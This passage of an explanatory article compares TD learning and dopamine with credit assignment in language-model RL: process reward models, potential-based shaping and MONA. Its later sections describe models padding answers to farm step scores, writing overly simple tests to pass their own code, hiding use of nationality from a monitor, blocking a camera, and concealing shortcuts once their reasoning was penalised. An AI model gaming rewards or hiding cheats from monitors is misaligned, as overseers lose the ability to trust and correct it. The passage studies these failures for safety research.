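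OPPO and RREDCoT address some of these objections. Neither needs anyone to label steps as correct, and in OPPO the checking program's result determines whether an answer's tokens count as good or bad, which makes it harder to exploit. But both methods need a known answer, and RREDCoT usually needs a full solution. Often neither is available when an agent is booking a trip or repairing a large program.

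Long agent tasks have strengthened the case for finer-grained credit assignment. Of the 56 papers that Zhang counts as core methods, 31 deal at least partly with single agents, compared with 21 on reasoning alone. A learned critic also suits these tasks better than VinePPO, which needs fresh rollouts that are hard to run for agents.

Trainers can also improve credit assignment for agents with a much cruder rule. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Resolving Action Bottleneck* that commands to the environment make up only 3–15% of what an agent writes, and the rest is reasoning. Their method, ActFocus, gives reasoning tokens less weight in each update and gives extra weight to command tokens where a fixed copy of the model is unsure. It adds no running time or memory. Across puzzles and a simulated shop, it raised success rates by an average of 17.0 percentage points with PPO and 34.6 with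 GRPO. In the most extreme case, the success rate of a model with half a billion parameters rose from 16.2% to 81.4% on Sudoku with PPO.

PPO already had a critic in these tests, so a gain this large suggests that the critic's credit for reasoning was very noisy. The gain doesn't show that reasoning matters less than commands, since the reasoning determines which command the agent gives. He and colleagues support their rule with a correlation of 0.54 between uncertainty at command tokens and how much results vary between attempts at the same task. For reasoning tokens, the correlation is about zero. But averaging over hundreds of tokens could hide a few important ones, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters.

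Standard practice has not yet changed as tasks have grown longer. In June 2026, Yang and colleagues left open whether methods that rely more on bootstrapping could do better.

### What outcome-only training lacks, according to three researchers

In autumn 2025, Patel interviewed three prominent researchers who all found outcome-only training wanting. They disagreed about what is missing.

Karpathy told Patel that after solving a problem, a person reviews the attempt and works out which parts went well, rather than making hundreds of attempts and reinforcing everything in the successful ones. He saw nothing equivalent in the language models of the time, though papers were starting to try it. He also warned against relying on language models as judges. He described a case in which the reward suddenly became perfect because the policy was producing solutions that ended in "dhdhdhdh", to which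 the judge gave full marks. Developers can train the judge to reject that string, but further training of the policy will lead to another string that works. He thought training a policy against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 updates but not for 1,000.

Sutskever emphasised prediction, giving the example of a chess player who loses a piece and doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on an approach and then finds it unpromising could immediately learn not to choose it again. When Patel raised DeepSeek's doubts about learning such values, Sutskever replied that the task might be difficult but was "nothing deep learning can't do". He expected value functions to make training more efficient, but said that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without". He thought the more fundamental problem was that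 models generalise far worse than people.

Sutskever also suggested that emotions affect the human value function in ways hardwired by evolution. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made bad financial decisions. This is a single case recalled from memory, and the damage could have affected much besides reward prediction.

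Sutton, who introduced TD learning, objects to building AI on language models. According to Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, a summary of his interview with Patel, he argues that animals and infants learn from consequences and predictions, not from examples of correct behaviour. He wants AI to learn from a continuous stream of sensation, action and reward, using TD learning to connect each moment to long-term goals.

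Karpathy wants a learner that looks back once it knows the result, while Sutskever and Sutton want one that predicts the result in advance. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute over whether dopamine is better explained by TD learning or by theories in which animals work backwards from a reward. Among methods for language models, VAPO improves the prediction, while InT and RREDCoT review a finished trace. Sutskever says that learning from outcomes alone works "more slowly", but on the 334 problems in the InT experiment, a model that learned this way would hardly ever succeed, so it might never learn to solve them in practice.

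### Is a critic like dopamine?

The answer depends on the method, because few of these signals are TD errors.

| Signal | What it provides | Does it bootstrap? | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Change in predicted reward | Probably, in part | Within a second or two |
| PPO critic, λ below 1 | Change in predicted reward | Yes | After the response |
| VinePPO | Change in measured success | No | After extra rollouts |
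| PRM trained on correctness | Validity of a step | No | Usually after the response |
| OPPO | Size of a change in predicted success | No | After the response |
| InT | A better step | No | After the response |

PPO's critic most resembles dopamine. Both indicate whether things now look better or worse than a moment ago, but not what the learner should have done. A correctness score measures a step against an outside standard, and InT also prescribes what the step should have been.

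OPPO computes each forecast from the previous one, but it doesn't bootstrap, because it doesn't train an earlier prediction on a later one. If the model stopped halfway through an answer, PPO could still learn from the critic's latest forecast, as the rats in the silencing experiment learned about a sound that was never followed by food. OPPO would also have a forecast, but couldn't learn from it without a mark, because the mark sets the direction of all the credit.

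Nearly all the language-model methods differ from dopamine in when learning happens. A burst of dopamine changes synapses while the animal is still behaving, and it has to arrive before the synapses' traces of recent activity fade. Training normally updates a language model only after the response is complete, even when a critic could give a forecast at every token, so on a task that takes days, all learning is delayed until the end. T-PPO, which is included in the survey by Yang and colleagues, is an exception because it updates the policy from unfinished responses.

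Dopamine and PPO's critic both send one number to many connections. The critic's TD error at a token is the same for every weight in the policy. But dopamine may not be a single signal, because it seems to carry information about more than value.

The signals also differ when a setback comes before a good result. An animal's dopamine dips when its prospects suddenly worsen, even if food arrives later. PPO with a low λ likewise penalises a step that lowers the forecast, even if the final answer is correct. OPPO's override turns that drop into positive credit, and the drop has no effect on the credit GRPO assigns.

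### Neurons named after dopamine

The internal workings of a language model might also resemble the dopamine system, whatever the training method. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, report that a few "value neurons" predict whether a model will succeed, and that a few "dopamine neurons" track changes in its chances of success. A neuron here is one entry in the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

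To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues used TD errors to train a probe, a small separate network that reads one layer and predicts success. They then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted about as well with less than 1% of its inputs, and they call the remaining inputs value neurons. To find dopamine neurons, they used fresh rollouts to estimate the chance of success at each paragraph break, then trained a second probe to predict the change in that chance over each paragraph. This probe also needed only a small share of its inputs.

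They then set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and tested the damaged model on MATH-500. The model was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B that normally scores 75.2%.

| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons for predicting the next token removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% |

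The neurons in the last column came from a similar probe with a goal unrelated to reward. Removing neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance, did less damage than removing value neurons, but in layer 3 it still cut the score to 48.2%. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also lowered accuracy on school-level problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, while scores on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four points. After Xu and colleagues removed value neurons from early layers, the dopamine neurons in later layers lost much of their ability to predict changes.

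The damage shows that these neurons matter, but not that they represent value. A model that lost only its estimate of how likely it was to succeed should get worse at predicting success, but not necessarily at algebra. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity, which could be important for many reasons. They also haven't shown that probes trained on different answers would select the same neurons.

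The intact factual recall is weaker evidence than it looks, because factual answers are short. If the damage gave each token a 1 in 400 chance of ruining the answer, whatever the task, 47% of 300-token solutions would be unaffected. Accuracy would then fall from 75.2% to about 35%, close to the measured 37.0%. But 99% of five-token factual answers would be unaffected. A fairer control would be a long task that doesn't depend on predicting success, such as copying or translating a page.

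The neurons' forecasts are also only modestly accurate. On the measure Xu and colleagues use, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Before the model began its answer, value neurons averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. The length of the question alone scored 0.62, and for one of the models it predicted better than the value neurons. By the end of an answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8.

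Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe for dopamine neurons only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3. Most changes in a trace are smaller than that, so the probe could do well largely by distinguishing big improvements from big setbacks. It still helped with search. When a model wrote four candidates for each next paragraph and the probe chose among them, accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice and 67.3% for the best alternative.

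"Dopamine neuron" is the more misleading of the two labels. Dopamine changes an animal's synapses, but the model in this study has fixed weights while it answers, so it doesn't learn from these neurons' activity. A trainer could use the neurons as a critic, but Xu and colleagues used them only to choose between paragraphs.

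## When do intermediate steps become rewarding in themselves?

Giving credit to a step can make the learner take it more often in the same situation, or it can make the step something the learner works for, so that it reinforces whatever led up to it. An experimenter can tell these effects apart by offering a new action that produces only the step. Suppose a rat presses a lever, hears a click and then gets food. Credit for the food makes the rat press more. If the rat also learns to pull a chain that produces only the click, the click has become a conditioned reinforcer, a cue that is rewarding in itself.

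The same distinction applies to language models. Outcome reward can lead a model to check its work more often, but extra checks bring no extra reward unless they produce more correct answers. If the trainer rewards each check, training reinforces anything that leads to more checks, including making extra mistakes and then finding them.

### Levers that rats gnaw

TD learning predicts conditioned reinforcement, because when a cue raises the predicted reward, the action before it receives credit. Dopamine responses fit this prediction. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reports that 75–80% of dopamine neurons fire in response to unexpected food or drink, and 60–75% respond similarly to cues that predict it. The silencing experiment described earlier showed that the response to a cue can drive learning about a sound that comes before it.

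An animal can know that a cue predicts food without finding the cue attractive. In a standard experiment, a lever slides into the cage for eight seconds, then food drops into a cup elsewhere, regardless of what the rat does. When the lever appears, some rats, called goal-trackers, go to the cup, while others, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and gnaw it. In 2009, Terry Robinson and Shelly Flagel let trained rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly, without food. Sign-trackers poked more than goal-trackers.

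In 2011, Flagel and colleagues compared the two kinds of rat again, this time measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* reports that the dopamine response moved from the food to the lever in sign-trackers but stayed at the food throughout training in goal-trackers, although they too had learned that the lever predicted food. Drugs that block dopamine receptors kept rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes a related experiment in which researchers injected a dopamine-receptor blocker into the core of the nucleus accumbens after training. Higher doses reduced sign-tracking more, while goal-tracking hardly changed.

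Flagel's group concludes in *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* that dopamine makes a cue attractive but isn't necessary for the cue to predict reward. This is probably too strong. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* reports that learning either response required D1 receptors, and that only D2 receptors made a difference between them. (That experiment used a lever to produce sign-tracking and a click to produce goal-tracking, so the cues differed as well as the responses.)

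These results are hard to explain if dopamine carries only a prediction error, because both kinds of rat should then show the same shift to the lever. Goal-trackers may make their predictions in some other way.

### Raccoons that kept their coins

Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for shows and advertising, described cases in which an intermediate step delayed the reward in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They taught a raccoon to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. When it had two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together, and it dipped them into the box and pulled them out again. The rubbing got worse over time, although it earned no food.

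Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and had to deposit four or five for each portion of food. They did this eagerly at first, but after some weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't get enough to eat. The same problem appeared in one pig after another.

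Raccoons rub and dip their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards an animal's inborn ways of feeding, which probably also explains why Staddon and Simmelhag's pigeons pecked at the wall. Their article shows that an animal can direct so much behaviour at a token that it loses the reward the token stands for. However, it is a trainers' account with few measurements, and it doesn't show that the coins had become conditioned reinforcers in the strict sense, because nobody tested whether a pig would learn something new just to get a coin.

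### Shouldn't the cue lose its value?

Ordinary TD learning corrects the value of cues that stop predicting reward. Each time the cue appears without food, it loses a fraction of its value. With a learning rate of 0.1, only 12% remains after 20 unrewarded trials. The errors within each trial also cancel. If the cue has value V, its appearance produces an error of +V and the missing food produces an error of −V, so an action that leads to the cue but not to food gets no net reinforcement.

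In an animal, the two errors may not reach the same synapses. If the food is due five seconds after the cue, the dopamine burst at the cue arrives while the action's eligibility trace is still strong. By the time of the dip, a trace with a one-second time constant has fallen below 1%, so the action keeps its credit. The dip could also be weaker than the burst, because dopamine neurons fire only three to five times a second at rest and their rate can't fall far below that, though Schultz argues that a pause in almost all of them at once is still a powerful signal. Either way, the cue can keep reinforcing new behaviour only until its own value has faded.

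The correction explains why useless cues eventually stop being rewarding, but it doesn't explain the cases above. In the sign-tracking experiment, the lever keeps predicting food and the rat loses nothing by gnawing it, so there is nothing to correct. The pigs' behaviour is harder to explain. Their coins still led to food, so the coins should have kept their value. But tossing a coin delays the food, so a TD learner should have come to prefer carrying it straight to the bank. Something other than the learned values of actions must have kept the pigs rooting.

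*Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that sign-tracking, unlike goal-tracking, also persists when the food loses its appeal. This is consistent with TD learning, in which a cue's stored value changes only when the animal meets the cue again and finds out what follows. TD learning would have more trouble explaining a cue that kept attracting the animal through many unrewarded trials. Some experiments suggest that sign-trackers are slower to stop responding in such trials, but *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that other researchers dispute the difference.

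### Paying for progress

People who train machines often add rewards for intermediate progress, which is known as reward shaping. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm did this in 1998 with a simulated agent that had to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near the starting point, because part of every circle led towards the goal. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* gives the similar example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

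In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of extra reward can't cause this. The trainer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the TD error with Φ as the value function and the actual reward left out. For a run of three moves, the discounted total of these additions is

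[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, as the predictions did in the sum of TD errors along a trajectory. If the run ends at s₃ and the potential there is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the learner started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best. The same holds for a run that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

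*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the theorem's converse: if the trainer assumes nothing further about the task, this is the only form of added reward for moves that is sure to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the original reward. The bicycle reward didn't have this form. With a potential that rose towards the goal, moving away would have cancelled the reward for moving closer.

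*A Unified Framework* shows that a loop can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes summarise the theorem as saying it can't. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every state in a loop has a potential of −1. Each move then earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1, and an endless loop earns a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Ending the run immediately also earns 0 + 1 = 1, so looping earns no more than stopping.

*Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for a learner that keeps its values in a table, shaping with a potential Φ is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of zero. The potential is a first guess at the values, which the learner then corrects from experience.

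### Twenty idle steps

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the trainer adds 0.1 for every valid step. "2 + 2 = 4" is a valid step. The alternative is to pay only the change in an estimate of the chance of success, which starts at 0.4, drops to zero at the end of the response, and comes from a critic that stays fixed during scoring. With no discounting, three possible responses earn these totals:

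| Response | Outcome only | Plus 0.1 per valid step | Plus change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 useful steps, right answer | 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 20 idle steps, no answer | 0 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| 5 useful and 20 idle steps, right answer | 1 | 3.5 | 0.6 |

If the trainer rewards each step, twenty idle steps earn more than a correct solution. If it instead rewards changes in the estimate, an idle step that leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing. Even if the critic mistakenly raises its estimate by 0.02 after each idle step, the drop to zero at the end cancels the whole gain. The first and third responses still tie, so this reward doesn't discourage padding either.

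A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone also stops the total from growing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) still recommends caution, because even a single bonus can change which run is best.

### Language models that padded their answers

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, came close to running the idle-step example as an experiment. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, rewarding right answers and adding a PRM's score for every step. These are its accuracies on the MATH test:

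| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |
| Plus clipped differences | 31.4% |

When step scores were summed, the model filled its answers with short steps that did nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such answer, to a question about a number sequence, scored a total of 146. The PRM still scored padding low, giving only 0.13 to a step that read "Step nothing". But a right answer was worth 5, which is less than the total for 39 steps at 0.13. Summing can therefore reward padding even if the PRM ranks steps sensibly, as long as bad steps score above zero.

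Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and then sets anything positive to zero, so acceptable steps get no reward and poor ones get a negative reward. The other fix rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score, so the total equals the first step's score however many steps follow. Both stopped the collapse, but together they beat plain outcome reward by less than a percentage point, so they mostly just kept the PRM from doing harm. With two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and normalising by length, some padded solutions still scored higher than the original in tests with artificial repetition.

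Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum of step scores with their minimum. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.7. If each step gets the sum of the scores from that point on, the credits are 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.7, so even the bad third step gets positive credit. Under their rule, every step up to and including the worst gets the minimum, −0.5, and the step after it gets 0, so adding more good steps doesn't change these credits.

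When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to maximize the sum of the PRM's step scores, performance collapsed at update 25. The model learned to write high-scoring opening remarks about how to approach the problem without solving it. When they used the minimum step score instead, training stayed stable for 200 updates, and the best version averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks, about the same as training with verified answers (48.3%). At around update 270, however, the model began to give replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes a response from left to right, so its scores can't take into account that no solution will follow. Using the minimum must also have contributed, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the model could avoid a lower reward by not attempting a solution.

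Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented this and gave the best average, 53.3%. But nearly all of its five-point lead over verified answers alone comes from one competition, AMC 2023, where the gap was nine of 40 questions.

Averaging the scores doesn't solve the problem either. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward in which 40% depended on the share of steps that the PRM marked correct. The model split simple operations into many small steps, which raises the share because one error in 5 steps gives 80%, but one in 20 gives 95%. Another rule divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model put its whole solution into a single step. The best results came from using the PRM's judgements only to cancel rewards and penalties, so that wrong steps in accepted solutions earned nothing and correct steps in rejected solutions weren't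 penalised. Without a further penalty on steps, even that rule led to padding.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps that reliably score. Designers now expect this behaviour, and the paper's process reward model deducts 0.3 when the reasoning goes in circles and the answer is wrong.

Agents can overdo rewarded steps even when training doesn't add up the scores across turns. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. Another model scored each turn, and they compared that score with those for the same turn in other attempts at the task. Each turn received only its own process credit and a share of the credit for the final result.

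| Training | Task score | Tool calls per run | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Plus turn scores throughout | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Plus turn scores, phased out | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge at first encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage and reconsidering a decision. The model then overused them until it ran out of turns. This resembles the pigs' behaviour, although nothing inborn was involved. Training ran for 50 updates, and phasing out the turn scores between updates 20 and 30 kept much of the early benefit. The gain over outcome reward was almost entirely in the longest type of task, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293.

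### Do process reward models inherit the guarantee?

The theorem covers a PRM only if the trainer rewards changes in the score, uses the same discount as for the main reward, and sets the potential to zero at the end. Rewarding the sum, average or minimum of step scores fails the first condition. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a PRM for robots, meets the first condition by design and proves that the intermediate terms cancel. Language models pose no special difficulty, since *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the potential may depend on the whole history.

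The difference rule of Gao and colleagues looks similar to potential-based shaping, but its rewards add up to the score of the first step, which the model writes. Raising that score from 0 to 1 adds as much expected reward as a 20-percentage-point increase in the chance of a right answer. The rule therefore limits how much the model can gain from exploiting the PRM, but doesn't prevent it from gaining that way.

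The cancelling argument requires the potential to be zero at the end of the response, not at the start. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims the guarantee for a model that scores the quality of reasoning, but it sets the potential of the bare question to zero, so the intermediate rewards add up to the score of the finished response. That score varies between responses, so one response can earn more total reward than another that is equally correct, just because the model scores it higher.

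Sources also disagree about whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof to argue that the guarantee still holds, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together. Language model training can avoid the problem by scoring every part of a finished response with the same copy of the PRM. The terms then cancel within that response, even if the next copy is different.

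The theorem holds for any potential, however inaccurate, so some developers are more cautious about accuracy than they need to be. *TACO* (2026), which describes a way of training models to use tools, rewards the change in estimated success between two points in a run. It calls the theorem a soundness argument and not a full guarantee, partly because its estimates are approximate. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) is similarly cautious because it lacks the true value function. *TACO*'s more important reason is that it normalises the signal and then applies it to whole groups of runs, instead of adding it to the reward at each step.

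Satisfying every condition limits what the PRM can do. GRPO compares answers to the same question, which all start from the same state. If the trainer adds the potential-based rewards to each answer's total, they sum to −Φ(s₀) for every answer, so subtracting the group average removes them and the PRM has no effect. If each token instead gets credit for all rewards from that point on, the PRM becomes another baseline, as Setlur and colleagues' prover would. For the PRM to do more, the trainer has to leave some of its rewards uncancelled, as Setlur and colleagues did.

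The guarantee also doesn't cover how fast the learner improves. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering exploration away from productive attempts, even though the best policy is unchanged. A trainer who wants valid steps for their own sake has to give up the guarantee, because it depends on no step adding to the total reward.

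## Is it safer to reward each step or only the result?

In reward hacking, a learner earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. For example, a coding model might pass its tests without solving the problem. Some safety researchers want to prevent this by rewarding only steps that people understand and approve of. Others warn that scoring a model's reasoning changes what the model writes but not what it does. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the score can apply to an action, a passage of reasoning or a forecast of success.

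### Steps that people can check

In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for rewarding steps in a post about the strategy of Ought, their research organisation. They contrast outcome-based systems, which trainers adjust according to final results, with process-based systems, which consist of small tasks that people understand and supervise separately. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a process-based system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard the irrelevant and badly designed ones, and summarise the rest. A person could check each of these steps without learning whether the supplements worked.

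Rewarding each step, or process supervision, has two advantages over rewarding only the result. It can be used for tasks that have no outcome to train on, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead. It also gives a system no extra reward for reaching a good result by hidden means, provided the supervisor judges each step on its merits, whereas a score based on results rewards anything that makes the results look good, including tampering with the measurements. For a system that advises a business, process supervision favours decisions that look good in advance to someone who has examined them thoroughly, rather than the decisions that look good in hindsight, which outcome training favours.

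Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training a whole system on one measure almost always gives a better score on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones. A commenter on Ought's post objected that people have limited time for supervision and might do better to spend it defining the outcome more carefully. This objection is strong when a program can check everything that matters about the result. For example, a valid proof is still valid if it was reached by a surprising route. The objection is weaker for business advice, where nobody can write down in advance everything that would make a result bad.

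Scoring every step with a process reward model isn't enough to provide the safety benefit, which also depends on whether the reward for later steps reaches the earlier ones.

### How training rewards preparation for a cheat

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, studied cheats that need at least two steps. In one of its tasks, a model first writes tests for a programming problem, and a grader scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The model then writes code, which is scored on passing those same tests, so the model can make the second step easy by writing very simple tests.

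With invented scores, the credit for the first step looks like this:

| Tests the model writes | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Credit if later reward counts | Credit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Too simple | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The grader gives both sets of tests the same score. But if the reward for the code is also credited to the first step, simple tests have an advantage of 0.4, so training makes them more common. This can happen without anyone approving of the simple tests or the model planning to cheat, as long as the model sometimes writes simple tests and then earns more reward for the code that follows.

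A single score for the whole run has this effect because every token shares it. Bootstrapping has the same effect. An accurate critic would predict a further reward of 1.0 after simple tests and 0.6 after thorough ones, so the TD error for the first step would also be 0.4 higher for simple tests. Setting λ to 0 doesn't prevent this, because the first step's error still includes the predicted later reward.

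Potential-based rewards don't help either, because if a cheat is the best policy under the original reward, they leave it the best.

### Approval in place of later reward

MONA, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, blocks this flow of credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate reward and expected later reward:

r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

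MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's approval:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. A model can therefore still learn plans that take many steps, but the foresight comes from the overseer, not from rewards the model later earns. In the TD error, MONA sets γ to 0 and includes the approval in the immediate reward.

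The overseer can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, and may take far longer to judge an action than the model took to choose it. But the approval must not depend on what actually happened after the action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this condition, training gives the model no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The model still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a poor action look good.

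The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in each. The first was the programming task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. In ten runs with each method, ordinary training produced simple tests and a high training reward, but the code did badly on thorough tests held back from training. MONA produced a lower training reward and better code. Both models tried the cheat during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

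In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. By design, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply lowered its score, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect its score.

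The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent that blocks the camera with one box can push in both and earn nearly 2. Blocking the camera earns nothing in itself, so an agent with MONA's one-step horizon had no incentive to do it, while agents with longer horizons learned to.

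These results are good evidence that the reach of the reward caused the cheating, since the rewards themselves were the same. The results are weaker evidence about long tasks, because the two language model tasks had only two steps each and the grid had only a handful of squares.

### Forecasts of success let the cheat back in

In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step training but changed the source of the approval. They had a second model, whose weights stayed fixed, make the loan decision, and used the result as the approval instead of a language model's rating of the rewrite. The model in training again learned to cheat, by writing applications that led the fixed model to use nationality.

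Many of the step scores described earlier have this weakness. Math-Shepherd's labels, VinePPO's values and the prover-based scores of Setlur and colleagues all depend on how well a model does after a step. A step that sets up a successful cheat therefore counts as progress, as it would with an accurate critic. These scores can make training more efficient, but if the final reward is flawed, they apply the same flaw to every step.

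How much safer the overseer's own forecast is depends on how the overseer makes it. In the most cautious option Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful an action would be if the AI continued the task, without seeing what the AI does next. An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. But traders who noticed a hidden sign of nationality in a loan application would predict a high score, and the overseer would approve the application without knowing why the predicted score was high. In the least cautious option, the overseer runs the whole task and passes the final reward back to each step, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

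### Penalising what a model writes

A reasoning trace can show cheating that isn't visible in the final result. In July 2025, according to the technology news site TNW (2026), around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called the ability to monitor reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. They asked developers to measure how well this monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

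One reason for its fragility is that a model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning in two ways. It can stop cheating, or it can stop mentioning the cheat. If an honest attempt passes the checking program 30% of the time and a shortcut always passes, a penalty of 0.5 for mentioning the shortcut gives these average rewards:

| Behaviour | No penalty on the text | Penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
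| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

The model gains by staying silent about a shortcut only when there is a penalty. Taking the shortcut silently is then its best option, however large the penalty is. The penalty could still reduce cheating if the model never took a shortcut silently, because training can't reinforce a behaviour that doesn't occur.

In October 2026, Google published an accidental test of this. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from it:

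| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts therefore became much rarer, while shortcuts seem to have become more common. If the features in the second row track the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. A careful reader could still have spotted most of the shortcuts, but a monitor that counted the terms would have shown a large improvement, because they had become 61% rarer.

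Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. The quoted comparison covers only mentions, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise. Google analysed one existing small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

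Anthropic, like Google, has let grading affect reasoning traces. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August 2026 report, that Anthropic has done this quite a lot.

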